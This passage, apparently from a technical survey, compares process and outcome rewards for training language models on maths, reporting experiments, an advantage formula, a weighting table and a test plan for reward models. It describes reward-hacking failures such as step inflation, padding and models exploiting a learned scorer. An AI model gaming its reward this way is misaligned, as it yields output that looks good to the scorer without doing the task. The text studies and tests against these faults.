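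With the format rules in place, using the verdict alone as the reward gave an average accuracy of 41.1% on three maths tests, compared with 38% for a reward based on checking the final answer. The best method reached 44.0% by using the verdict but ignoring correct steps in failed solutions and incorrect steps in successful ones. Even this method led to step inflation without a penalty on the number of steps.

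#### Collapse to short outputs

Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on process rewards alone. Its responses got shorter and eventually became meaningless strings. The researchers give no figures for this run, but they offer an explanation. Suppose 40 early tokens each have an advantage of −0.1, because their segment scored slightly below average, and a later token has an advantage of +1. The early tokens contribute −4 in total, so the update makes the whole sequence up to the later token less likely. Over many updates, the model stops reaching the later token. This argument assumes that the tokens' gradients are all about the same size and don't interact. The researchers describe their proof as incomplete.

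Their remedy adds an outcome term to every token's advantage:

advantage = (step score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (outcome reward − average outcome reward in the group)

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so a step that scores 0.8 contributes 1.04. If outcomes are +1 or −1 and half the attempts are right, that step's tokens get 2.04 in a right solution and 0.04 in a wrong one. Compared with outcome rewards alone, this method raised accuracy on MATH from 61.2% to 64.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 69.8% to 72.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. An existing method that uses only the lowest step score reached 64.2% and 71.4%, so the new method has little or no measurable advantage over it.

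The fixed constants mattered more. When the team calculated the mean and standard deviation from the current attempts instead, accuracy peaked at 64.0% but fell to almost zero from the sixth epoch.

#### Different weights for the two rewards

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) directly varied the weights on process and outcome rewards while training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for using more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer.

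| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

Process rewards alone did best here but led to collapse in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used quite different rewards. Here, a program compared the steps with a reference solution, so the language model had no learned scorer to exploit, and a full set of matching calculations usually includes the final answer. The length penalty also discouraged padding.

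The most accurate model wrote some of the worst reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome rewards alone and 60% for the 0.9/0.1 mixture. Its number of steps also differed most from the reference. Palandye and colleagues ran each condition once, so the dip at 0.1 could be due to chance, and they warn that even the ten-point difference between the two pure rewards is only indicative.

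### A test plan for a mixed model

Step accuracy and whole-output accuracy need separate tests, because a single average can hide poor performance on one of them. The plan below also covers the faults described in this section.

1. Train three versions with the same backbone and the same number of updates: one on step-level pairs, one on whole-output pairs and one on both. Without the first two, there is no way to tell whether mixing helped.

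2. Measure accuracy on held-out pairs from unseen problems, separately for each kind of pair and each source dataset. Within each group, compare the pairs in which the longer text wins with those in which the shorter one does. Lambert suggests a small held-out set of 50 to 200 examples for use while tuning. That is enough to catch a broken run, but at 80% accuracy even 200 independent pairs leave a standard error of 2.8 points, too much to choose between similar mixtures.

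3. Test error detection on ProcessBench, which has 3,400 solutions that human experts checked. Report accuracy on flawed and correct solutions as well as the combined F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels recognised 95% of the correct solutions to olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems but found only 4% of the errors, for an F1 score of 7.7. PRMBench offers a finer-grained test of process reward models.

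4. Test a Bradley-Terry model on sibling steps too, by pairing each wrong step with a corrected version after the same prefix. Its ProcessBench score depends on a threshold, so a low score could mean that the zero point varies between problems and not that the model can't recognise mistakes.

5. Test whole-output judgment on RewardBench 2, which covers factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus and ties. It is much harder than the original. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model that Xie and colleagues trained scored 30.1 on it, after scoring above 72 on RewardBench.

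6. Run best-of-N selection on the intended tasks, and report majority voting and the share of problems with at least one right candidate. In the Qwen team's best-of-8 tests, those two figures were 66.2% and 74.7%, so a perfect selector could have gained only 8.5 points over a simple vote. If the model will guide a beam search, test that separately, with several prefixes kept at each level.

7. Rescore a sample of outputs after lengthening the steps, removing the end token or moving the step boundaries. A good model's rankings should barely change.

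8. Before a long reinforcement learning run, do a short one and track the number of steps, the output length and accuracy on problems with known answers. If the reward rises while accuracy stands still, read the outputs.
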